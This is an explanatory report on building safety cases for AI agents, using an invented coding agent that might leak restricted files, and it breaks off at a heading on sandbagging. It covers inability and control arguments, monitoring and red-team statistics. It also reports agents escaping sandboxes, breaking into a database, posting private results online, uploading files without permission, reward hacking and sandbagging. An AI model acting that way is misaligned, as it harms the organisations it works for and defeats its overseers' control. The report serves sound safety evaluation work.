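# Safety cases for AI agents: evidence that an agent cannot do harm and evidence that monitoring would stop it

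## What a safety case is and what it must show about an agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers developed the practice for dangerous machinery, and researchers, governments and AI companies are now adapting it to AI. In Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as an argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for one use in one setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites this definition in its own work on AI. The restriction to one use and setting matters a good deal for AI, because a program that is harmless on a laptop with no network connection may be dangerous once it has a company's passwords.

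In nuclear power and aviation, the company that builds or runs a system typically writes a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to license the system, and a reviewer, sometimes the regulator, checks it. Engineers start from a top claim, for example that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe. They then split it into claims about components, processes and operating conditions, and support those with design checks, test results and formal proofs, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that their systems were safe by following fixed design rules, and critics objected that the rules did not push a company to work out whether its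 own plant was safe. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

A claim in a safety case is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot break into the file server". Evidence is the material that establishes the facts, such as test results, audit reports and logs. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Two hundred failed attempts to break into a practice server support the claim only if someone explains why the agent would also fail on the real one. Many developers draw the safety case as a tree in goal structuring notation, a flow-chart format that is standard in the UK. Claims go in rectangles, strategies for splitting a claim into smaller ones go in parallelograms, and evidence goes at the bottom of each branch.

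Safety cases are harder to make for AI than for a part such as a valve, whose behaviour an engineer can predict from its design. Developers find out what a large language model can do by testing it after training, so a safety case for AI relies more on tests of behaviour than on knowledge of the design. Lee and colleagues add that a company using a model may not control when its supplier changes it. The safety case can therefore go out of date even if nobody at the company has changed the system.

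### System cards and safety frameworks

AI companies already publish two kinds of safety document, but neither is a safety case. One is the system card, a report issued with a new model that describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that an OpenAI staff member led the writing of these cards for the company's launches. A card can contain a lot of useful evidence, but a safety case is "not just a collection of decision-relevant information," as Buhl and colleagues put it. Its author must also explain why the information is enough.

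A safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its advanced models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such frameworks. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and lists the safeguards that each threshold triggers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones.

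A developer can base a safety case on its framework, but must also justify the framework. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards only for agents above some level of hacking skill. Showing that an agent falls below that level proves compliance, but it doesn't prove that the agent will keep confidential files inside the company, because uploading a file to a public website takes almost no hacking skill.

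Full safety cases for AI are still more an aim than a regular practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

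### What an agent adds

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, with little human direction. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it. Tools also widen the range of possible harms to whatever the agent's permissions allow.

Long tasks make testing harder. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, points out that the risks of models that work in many steps may not show in a single answer. An agent can begin sensibly and drift later. OpenAI described a case in July 2026 in which an agent noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, began exploring other live machines belonging to the employee it worked for, and then tried and failed to reach colleagues' machines. It had no good reason to do so. OpenAI judged the incident minor,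 and it probably was, but a test made of short questions would be unlikely to have revealed it.

The number of copies also matters. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but a company that runs 100,000 sessions a day should expect it about once a day.

Finally, a safety case has to cover the period before public release, because agents do much of their work then. Companies first use new models on their own code and experiments. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports two cases from July 2026 in which models that the public never had access to caused problems outside the company. In one, models without their usual guardrails escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, while cheating on a test of hacking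 ability. In the other, a model that had been told to keep its benchmark results private found a way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

These incidents also differ from misuse, in which a person uses the agent to cause harm. For example, an employee might tell the agent to copy secret files to a competitor, or an outsider might hide instructions in a document that the agent will read. When an agent acts against instructions, no person wants the harm. The same files may reach the competitor either way, but a developer needs different evidence to rule out each case. To rule out misuse, the developer must show that people cannot get the agent to do the harmful act, or cannot benefit from it if they do. To rule out harm from the agent's own actions, the developer has to consider that the agent may know the company's systems well and may work at the problem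 for hours at machine speed. An agent and a malicious person may also pursue the same end, which combines the two cases.

### The coding agent

One example can illustrate the whole method. A company that develops AI gives its engineers a coding agent that reads and edits the company's code, runs programs on its computers and works for hours on tasks they assign. The agent can access restricted files containing customer data, research results and the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need to run a copy). The company wants to claim that the agent will not send restricted files outside the company.

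The example is invented, but it resembles a real incident. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. The agent took a shortcut to finish its task, and nothing in the account suggests a plot. The claim about restricted files therefore has to cover shortcuts as well as plots.

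The company can use containment and monitoring to keep the files from leaving. Containment limits what the agent can reach, for example with a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs), a network that blocks internet connections, or permissions that open only some folders. A monitor is a person or program that reads what the agent does and raises alerts. Monitors can also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, which may reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. Some monitors also check activity inside the model. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs classifiers on this activity at every word fragment its models produce, and that the classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators.

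To test its safeguards, the company needs a red team of people or models assigned to make them fail. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its sandboxes. A red team that tries hard and fails provides evidence of safety, but AISI adds that someone must also show that the team was capable enough and had reason to try.

### Six steps from a system to a verdict

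*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step procedure modelled on older engineering methods for finding ways a design could fail.

The developer begins by defining the system and the decision. The system includes the model, the software around it, the people who review alerts and the procedures they follow. For the coding agent, the decision might be to let 500 engineers use it on the main code base for six months. Those six months are the deployment window, the period the case covers, and extending it requires a new assessment.

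Next, the developer specifies unacceptable outcomes. "The agent will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer lists concrete events instead, such as "model weights leave the company's servers". Each event needs a limit on its probability. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% over the window as an example, while a sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets the limit at one chance in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more. Worse outcomes call for lower limits, which partly explains the gap. Aviation regulators use a grid with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. Our coding agent's owner could do the same, with a stricter limit for leaked weights than for a leaked design memo.

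The third step is to justify assumptions about the setting, which cover everything the case relies on that does not depend on how the AI behaves. For example, the case may assume that the network blocks work as documented and that an outsider could not steal the weights without the agent's help. Independent auditors can test such assumptions by attacking the company's security.

A large deployment is too complicated to analyse as a whole, so the developer splits it into parts. One natural part is a single agent session together with its monitor.

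In the fifth step the developer assesses each part alone. The simplest calculation gives each of $n$ sessions the same independent probability $p$ of causing the outcome, which makes the total risk $1-(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 sessions and a risk of one in a thousand each, that comes to 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this model because it ignores what a developer does after catching an attempt. If the company shuts every agent down at the first clear attempt, what matters is whether an attempt succeeds before one is caught. Let $s$ be the probability that a given attempt succeeds and $c$ the probability that the monitor catches it. An attempt that does neither leaves the agent free to try again, and the chance that success comes first works out as

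$$\frac{s}{s+c}.$$

If 2% of attempts succeed and 78% end in an alert, the probability that an attempt succeeds before one triggers an alert is 2.5%. The developer multiplies this by the probability that any serious attempt occurs in the window. The formula's weak point is that it treats attempts as independent, when an agent that tries, fails and escapes notice may have learned something about the monitor. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the agent a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its success rate. The calculation also assumes that the company would shut everything down after an alert, which is expensive and would require someone to give the order.

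The last step is to assess how the parts interact. Many agents might try to cause harm at once, so that some succeed before anyone can respond. They might pool what they know, or hold hostage a service that people depend on. The interaction could also be more mundane. In the coding example, one session might copy a restricted file into a shared folder, and a second session, which has permission to publish documentation, might publish the folder. Neither action would look alarming to a monitor that reads one session at a time. The methods for this step are the least developed. A developer can train one agent to attack a monitor as hard as possible, but training a thousand agents to attack together is hardly practical.

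### Inability, control and trustworthiness

The fifth step consists mostly of showing that a part will not cause the outcome. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible reasons into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond.

An inability argument claims that the agent could not cause the outcome even with all restrictions removed. For the coding agent, the company would have to show that the agent could not get a restricted file out even from an unmonitored machine. That looks hopeless for an agent with ordinary computer skills and an internet connection. The argument is more likely to work for outcomes that are harder to cause, such as breaking into a well-defended server to reach files that the agent has no permission to open.

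A control argument is an argument that the monitoring and containment in place would prevent the agent from causing the outcome, even if it tried. The company accepts that the agent knows how to upload a file, and tries to show that the network would block the upload or that a monitor would catch it in time.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the agent would not cause the outcome even though it could. The developer has to establish how the agent behaves across many situations, including ones that no test covered and ones where the agent might expect to get away with it.

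The fourth kind is deference, in which the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible, much as the diamond's owner might rely on the judgement of a security firm. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought AI systems were far from credible enough for this.

### The claim tree for the coding agent

Put together, the upper part of the tree looks like this.

- Top claim: over the next six months, the probability that the coding agent sends restricted files outside the company stays below the agreed limit.
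  - Setting: the network blocks, file permissions and logs work as documented, and no intruder controls the machines on which the agent runs.
  - Misuse: no employee or outsider can use the agent to get restricted files out.
  - One session: no single session sends restricted files out against instructions.
    - Inability: the agent lacks the skill to reach the best-protected files.
    - Control: for files that the agent can reach, containment blocks the routes out, or monitors catch an attempt in time for someone to stop it.
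    - Trustworthiness: the agent does not attempt it.
  - Many sessions: agents working at the same time cannot together do what one alone cannot.

The level below these claims lists the routes by which a file might leave: a direct upload, a file placed in a software package that the company later publishes, or a message that persuades an engineer to send it. The evidence is on the level below the routes.

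The branches join in two different ways. The four claims directly under the top one must all hold, and a single failure brings the case down. Under "one session", by contrast, the control and trustworthiness arguments can back each other up: for a file that the agent can reach, either one is enough. Developers who want a number can assign each claim a probability and combine them, as engineers have done for some NASA spacecraft. Where only one of two arguments needs to hold, the case fails only if both do. Let $f$ be the probability that the first argument fails, and $g$ the probability that the second fails too once the first has failed. The chance that both fail is then

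$$f \times g.$$

How much a second argument helps depends on $g$. Suppose the company gives its control argument a 95% chance of holding and its trustworthiness argument a 90% chance. If the failures are independent, both arguments fail in 0.5% of cases. But an agent clever enough to slip past the monitor may also be clever enough to behave well whenever it suspects a test. If the trustworthiness argument holds in only 60% of the cases where the control argument fails, both fail in 2% of cases, four times as often, even though each argument's overall chance of holding is unchanged.

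## The argument that an agent lacks a dangerous ability

In the coding agent's claim tree, the inability claim covers the best-protected files, which sit on a server the agent has no permission to open. The main attraction of an inability argument is that, if the agent cannot break in, the company can protect those files without any safeguard on the agent or knowledge of its goals. A plotting agent, a careless one and one that follows a malicious employee's instructions would all fail for lack of skill.

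It is hard for a developer to show that an agent lacks an ability. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can easily show that an agent has an ability by having it do the relevant tasks. If the agent fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect evidence of inability. In a direct test, the agent attempts the dangerous act or something close to it, such as breaking into a copy of the server. In an indirect test, it attempts something that requires a skill the act depends on. For example, if the agent cannot spot a faulty login check in a page of code, it probably cannot exploit one on a live machine. Indirect tests help when direct ones are expensive (a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants), but they require the further assumption that the act depends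 on the skill.

### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard inability argument in six premises. For the server, they come to this:

1. The red team has found the strategies by which an unrestricted agent, or a person using it, could get in.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks chosen so that an agent that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
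3. The agent fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at the tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the agent has.
5. The agent stays incapable for the whole deployment window, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the agent itself.

No red team finds every strategy. One that spends weeks on the server's login page may overlook the machine that holds the server's backups. The usual response is to test the easiest strategies, because an agent that cannot carry those out should also fail at harder ones. This works only if the team knows which strategies are easiest for an agent. These may differ from the easiest ones for a person, since an agent can, for example, read all of the company's code overnight.

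The second premise has to link an agent's performance on a safe test to its ability to carry out a dangerous act. To test whether an agent could steal model weights by breaking into a lab's servers, Clymer and colleagues suggest a proxy task in which it looks for weaknesses in a login system, given the relevant information. To test whether an agent could earn money and copy itself across the internet, they suggest having it open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Both tasks are deliberately much easier than the dangerous acts, so an agent that fails them is unlikely to manage those acts, though one that passes may still be harmless.

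The agent may still cause harm in a way the proxy does not test. For example, an agent that cannot find a flaw in a login system may persuade an administrator to give it a password. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also warns that scores on proxy tasks do not always predict what happens in real decisions, especially when people and AI work together. The paper proposes a numerical index of how similar two tasks are. Researchers would extend a result to a distant task only after the proxy had predicted performance on closer ones, for example with an $R^2$ above 0.25 on new data. A proxy that meets this threshold accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance, which is reasonable for research but low for a safety case.

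Testers can also get a low score by using poor prompts or tools, and an agent might underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The third premise is meant to deal with both. Red teamers do the proxy tasks themselves, record how they did them, and train the agent on the recordings. Clymer and colleagues (2024) considered this the best method available. They trusted reinforcement learning less because it strengthens behaviour that already earns a reward and does not directly push a model to explore intelligently. By contrast, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning to raise a model's hacking ability in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that training on another model's successful solutions barely helped.

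That disagreement bears on the fourth premise, which probably has the weakest support of the six. Clymer and colleagues list several ways fine-tuning could miss an ability. The agent might be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations leave out, or the demonstrations might be too few or too alike. The training might fail for technical reasons, or a sufficiently advanced agent might even resist it. The practical reply is to try several methods and stop only when further effort brings little improvement, although this cannot rule out a method that nobody has thought of.

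The fifth premise is that the agent will continue to lack the ability over time. Our coding agent may read the company's security manuals in its second month and receive a new debugging tool in its third. People or other agents could also help it. For example, a second agent that is better at hacking could give it a working attack. The company can retest the agent after every change, or forecast how fast its ability will grow and leave room for that growth. Retesting is useful only if the company can still withdraw the agent, which is possible when the agent runs on the company's own machines but not when a developer has published the model's weights.

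Finally, a red team may have less time and fewer people than others who try to draw out the dangerous ability. It may have three weeks, while 500 engineers have six months and the agent itself can work all night. Better scaffolding, the software and prompting methods that turn a model into an agent, has raised abilities sharply before, and Clymer and colleagues doubt that a red team will find the best scaffolding for a given task. They suggest identifying possible attackers, their resources and their motivation, and testing the agent's own ability to plan. They also call for a margin of safety, so that the agent is far from having the dangerous ability. The same margin is the main reply to unexpected learning and to imperfect fine-tuning, so the argument depends heavily on how wide it is.

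Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as potentially strong for today's weaker systems but hard to extend to powerful ones. They expect that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous abilities. For example, engineers want the coding agent to find security flaws in the company's code, but the inability argument holds only if the agent lacks that skill, among others.

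### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides the first detailed template for arguing that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability. Earlier papers had only sketched such arguments. The template links a main claim about cyber risk to individual test scores. It uses a hypothetical AI system, so a developer would have to fill in the results.

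The main claim is that deploying the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical limits reliably. A company that wanted to show that the risk is below 0.1% would need more than this template.

Goemans and colleagues first divide cyberattacks into conventional attacks, which use techniques already in circulation, and novel ones. A developer can list the conventional attacks and test for them. For novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance, the developer watches how people use the system after release, revises the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and takes the system offline in an emergency. The argument about novel attacks is closer to a control argument than to an inability argument. They identify two defeaters, their term for reasons why a claim may fail despite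 the evidence: harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each with a specific attacker, method and target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks. The claim is that, even with the AI's help, this person would find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power or water supply, less effectively than a security professional with one to three years' experience. The developer tests the least demanding risk models first. One defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may need their help to draw up the list of risk models.

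The developer then turns the risk model into proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding weaknesses and the other tests exploiting them. A computer can mark the answers by checking for the string. To set a pass mark, the developer needs to know how the data analyst and the junior professional would score with only internet search. The best way to find out is to test people like them, but volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation. The evaluators may also be under commercial pressure to pick tasks on which the system does badly, which is a reason to have outsiders check the selection.

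In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the AI's help, and the developer measures whether that help improves their performance. In an automated test, the AI attempts the tasks as an agent, either on its own or with occasional hints. The developer needs both because an attacker with some programming skill could build an agent that does more than the attacker could do by chatting with the same model.

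The bottom level of the tree contains the test results, such as a claim that the system scored no higher than the junior professional on the tasks about finding weaknesses. The developer must also show that the testers tried hard enough, with records of the prompts, tools and fine-tuning they used and an independent review of the transcripts. The effort required depends on the attacker. A state intelligence service might own a private database of security flaws and could train the model on it, which the developer could not do. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the pass mark conservatively to allow for this, which again adds a margin.

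A company worried about its own coding agent would have to change the template, because Goemans and colleagues wrote it mainly for misuse and left AI systems acting on their own to later work. In the company's risk model, the agent itself attacks the server, so the pass mark has to be based on the skill needed to get into that server rather than on how much the agent improves a person's performance.

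### What a run of failures shows

The company might have its agent attack a copy of the server 300 times and see it fail every time. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest success rate that the results leave reasonably open, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

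$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. As a first approximation for systems in heavy use, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts by the success rate to get the expected number of successes. At a rate of 1%, that is about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the 300 failures cannot show that.

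Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless from "zero events detected", and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Ruling out rare successes can take more tests than the company can run. If it wants at most a 0.1% chance of any success in 10,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be below about one in ten million. By the same rule, showing this would take 30 million attempts in a row without a success, which is impractical when each attempt lasts hours. Even comparing two models can be impractical. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand runs per model typically produced no failures, so the counts could not show whether fine-tuning had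 made failures rarer.

The 300 attempts are also unlikely to be independent. If the company sets 30 different challenges and gives the agent ten tries at each, the agent may make the same mistake ten times. In the worst case, this leaves only 30 independent failures and an upper bound near 10%. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated the share of challenges that a model would solve at least once in $k$ tries. They used the formula

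$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how much the tries resemble one another. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tries are independent, and if it is lower, each retry adds less. For their hacking-trained model, they estimated that it would take 367 tries to solve 75% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. They thought that this many might be feasible for an attacker searching published code in private, but a deterrent for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

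A developer can learn more from each failed attempt by measuring how close it came to success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for single prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every prompt has some probability $q$ of producing a harmful answer, even if the first answer is harmless. They converted each probability into a score, $-\log(-\log q)$, and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts grows. They extended this line to forecast the highest $q$ among tens of thousands of prompts from a test of a few hundred. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

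The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones and, in the misuse experiments, that attackers do not adapt. Its forecasts of the worst prompt were also too low about a third of the time. A company could not easily calculate the probability that an agent completes a particular break-in lasting several hours, so it would have to score partial progress instead.

These calculations apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. If the agent failed thirty million times to break into the copy, the company could estimate the agent's success rate against the copy very accurately, but it could not use any statistical rule to determine from those results whether the real server has an easier way in.

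### The margin between the test and the real task

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that a few failed attempts to elicit harm can sometimes be stronger evidence of safety than hundreds. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the failures are if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. If a worrying model would give a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, and an acceptable model to one in two thousand, the worrying model is 77% as likely as the acceptable one to get through a 520-prompt test without a harmful answer. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence about which model the developer has. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean answers would shift the odds tenfold toward the acceptable model. If a procedure would succeed in eliciting harm from nine out of ten dangerous models but only one in ten safe ones,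 a single failure would shift the odds ninefold toward the model being safe.

Kaur also argues that when harmful answers are rare, a test that finds none is almost no evidence that the model could not produce one under any method of testing, which is what an inability argument claims. Kaur's argument seems right for a test that even a dangerous model would nearly always fail, so the company needs tasks that a dangerous agent would usually pass.

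To build in a margin, the company can give the agent tasks well short of breaking into the server, chosen so that any agent able to break in would do them easily. Suppose such an agent would pass an easier task nine times in ten. If the tries are independent, it would fail five times in a row only once in 100,000. An agent that can break into the copy 1% of the time would fail there 300 times in a row about once in 20. Five failures on the easier task can therefore be stronger evidence that the agent lacks the ability than 300 failures on the copy. But the nine-in-ten figure is a judgement about how the two tasks relate, and the company has to defend it with evidence about real attacks or with expert opinion.

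METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding agent from OpenAI, allowed for six months of further development. METR assessed whether OpenAI could, in that time, produce agents that speed up AI research more than tenfold or agents that obtain resources and evade shutdown. It first measured the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the agent succeeds half the time. On 170 tasks, most of them in software, the time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the trend forward pessimistically and reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable projections stayed under 20 hours, and it judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

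This is a better argument than a count of failures. It covers a stated period, and METR had reason to think the test overstates real ability. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when running a vending machine. METR also reported that the agent failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours, but five failures alone are consistent with a success rate of up to about 45%.

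The margin was smaller when METR counted cheating runs as successes and dropped seven faulty tasks. The estimate rose to 5 hours 15 minutes and the top of the range to 17.4 hours, before any projection. METR still considered this far from concerning. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, including that OpenAI had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR warned that a breakthrough could break the trend.

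An agent must succeed reliably at many tasks to survive on the internet, so a 50% chance of failing at long tasks is substantial evidence that it lacks this ability. But an agent needs to succeed only once to leak restricted files, so the choice of a 50% success rate gives the coding agent's owner less assurance about leaks. METR did not set out to cover that case, and its evaluation excluded both misuse and sabotage of AI companies.

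### Later reports by developers

Wallace and colleagues give the fullest example of a developer testing for inability in the way the template describes. They studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so OpenAI could not rely on them. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and trained the model as that attacker might. They first trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests. To make it better at hacking, they then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it web access but blocking pages that contained the solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

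They also used five simulated networks in which an agent has to chain several steps together. Every model they tried scored 0% on these, except when given hints. The special training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Many of the failures came from general weaknesses of agents and had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, gave up early on promising approaches and made mistakes with its tools. Ordinary progress in agents could remove these weaknesses without anyone teaching the model more about security. The 0% scores may also overstate the safety margin, because a person or another agent might supply a hint.

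The study departs from the template in its pass mark. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for hacking and compared gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold. Since gpt-oss did no better than o3 on hacking, they concluded that it was below the threshold too. This comparison is cheaper than testing people, but any mistake in the judgement about o3 carries over to gpt-oss. In deciding on the release, they also considered how much it would add to what other published models can already do. They recognised that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. They also listed as limitations that their training set had no examples of zero-days, flaws that a software maker does not yet know about, and that their scaffolding was simple.

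OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below "High" for cybersecurity in the agent's system card, but expected later models to cross that threshold "in the near future". A company could still have used this judgement in a safety case for that agent, but not for its successors.

Google DeepMind has made an inability case arguing that a model lacks certain abilities it would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share. Outside reviewers were not convinced. They argue in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that one set of tests was narrow, that others were less independent than their number suggested, and that nothing ruled out sandbagging. They also argue, based on experience in safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision about a system whose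 inner workings nobody understands.

A later safety case reused parts of DeepMind's but relied more on monitoring and other safeguards. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), many of the inherited defeaters would be fatal to an argument based on inability alone but weaken the new case less. One defeater was that the human scores used for comparison were unreliable enough to reverse the result on two of five tasks. The paper argues that there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch altogether. That may go too far for outcomes that require rare skill, but it is hard to dispute when the pass marks are this uncertain.

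### The server, route by route

The coding agent's owner has to show that the agent cannot use any route into the server. The red team might list three very different routes: exploiting a flaw in the server's software, persuading an administrator to grant access, and using a password left in the company's code.

Exploiting a flaw takes the most skill, so it suits an inability argument best. The company could set tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the agent gets one page of code and is told that it contains a flaw. In the next, it attacks a copy of the server with a hint about where to look, and in the hardest it attacks the copy with no help. If the agent fails all of them after serious fine-tuning, the company has a wide margin and can reasonably rely on that margin until the agent or its tools change. If the agent fails 300 times without help but succeeds in 40% of attempts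 with a hint, the company has almost no margin, because an engineer could give the hint away in a code comment.

Persuasion is harder to rule out. A realistic test needs real administrators, and the agent is useful to engineers partly because it writes clear, helpful messages. The company could require a second person to approve every request for access, but it would then be relying on a safeguard rather than on the agent's inability to persuade.

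Using a password left in code takes no special skill. An agent that reads a lot of code will probably come across one eventually, and it already knows how to log in. The inability argument therefore fails for this route, even if the agent is bad at hacking. The company has to find and remove such passwords, then show that none remain within the agent's reach.

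## When a low test score can be trusted

Suppose the coding agent fails every task leading up to a server break-in, from the single page of code to the full copy. The agent may be unable to break in, but weak elicitation, sandbagging, or a difference between the test and real use could also have produced the low score.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and it is weak if somebody else could get more out of the same model. For example, the testers might run the coding agent in a simple program that drops its oldest notes when its memory fills up, so it forgets a network address it found an hour earlier. If an engineer later runs the agent in a better program, the agent can break in even though the company's safety case rules this out.

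In sandbagging, the agent deliberately keeps its own score low. It may stop short of a break-in it could complete because it has read in the company's documents that any agent with a high hacking score will lose access to the code base. The company then relies on the low score and leaves the server without extra safeguards.

The test may also differ from real use. The testers give the agent two hours on a freshly built copy of the server, while in use it has six months, and the real server still has old accounts that nobody thought to copy. Even if the agent and the testers both do their best, the score does not cover the setting in which the agent will work. This difference undermines the link between the proxy task and the real act, whereas weak elicitation and sandbagging undermine the premise that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the agent has.

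### Weak elicitation

Testers can change a score substantially without changing the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which AISI had models attack simulated networks. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting such a result as performance under the budget tested, because the models' maximum performance is still unknown.

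An agent's score also depends on its scaffolding, the software around the model. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when its scaffolding used compaction, which preserves the information a task needs as a long session goes on. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from the work of companies that use agents, the choice of coding program affected scores as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex.

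A low success rate may not mean much if attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. If an agent's break-in attempts cost $5 each and 2% succeed, a break-in costs $250 on average, which would deter very few attackers. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report this cost alongside the success rate.

A score can also be low because developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper bound on ability. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes this policy and suggests that it explains the few large jumps in the model's biology scores. Counting refusals this way can overstate the model's ability, but that is the safer error for an inability argument.

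Evaluators sometimes lower a score after reviewing the runs. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, or getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those runs, the estimate was about 6 hours. This correction is right for measuring programming skill, but it might be wrong for assessing whether the coding agent could do harm, because a shortcut can also give the agent access to a restricted file.

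AISI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, even when the model succeeds. It spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time AISI used the network. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

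### Sandbagging

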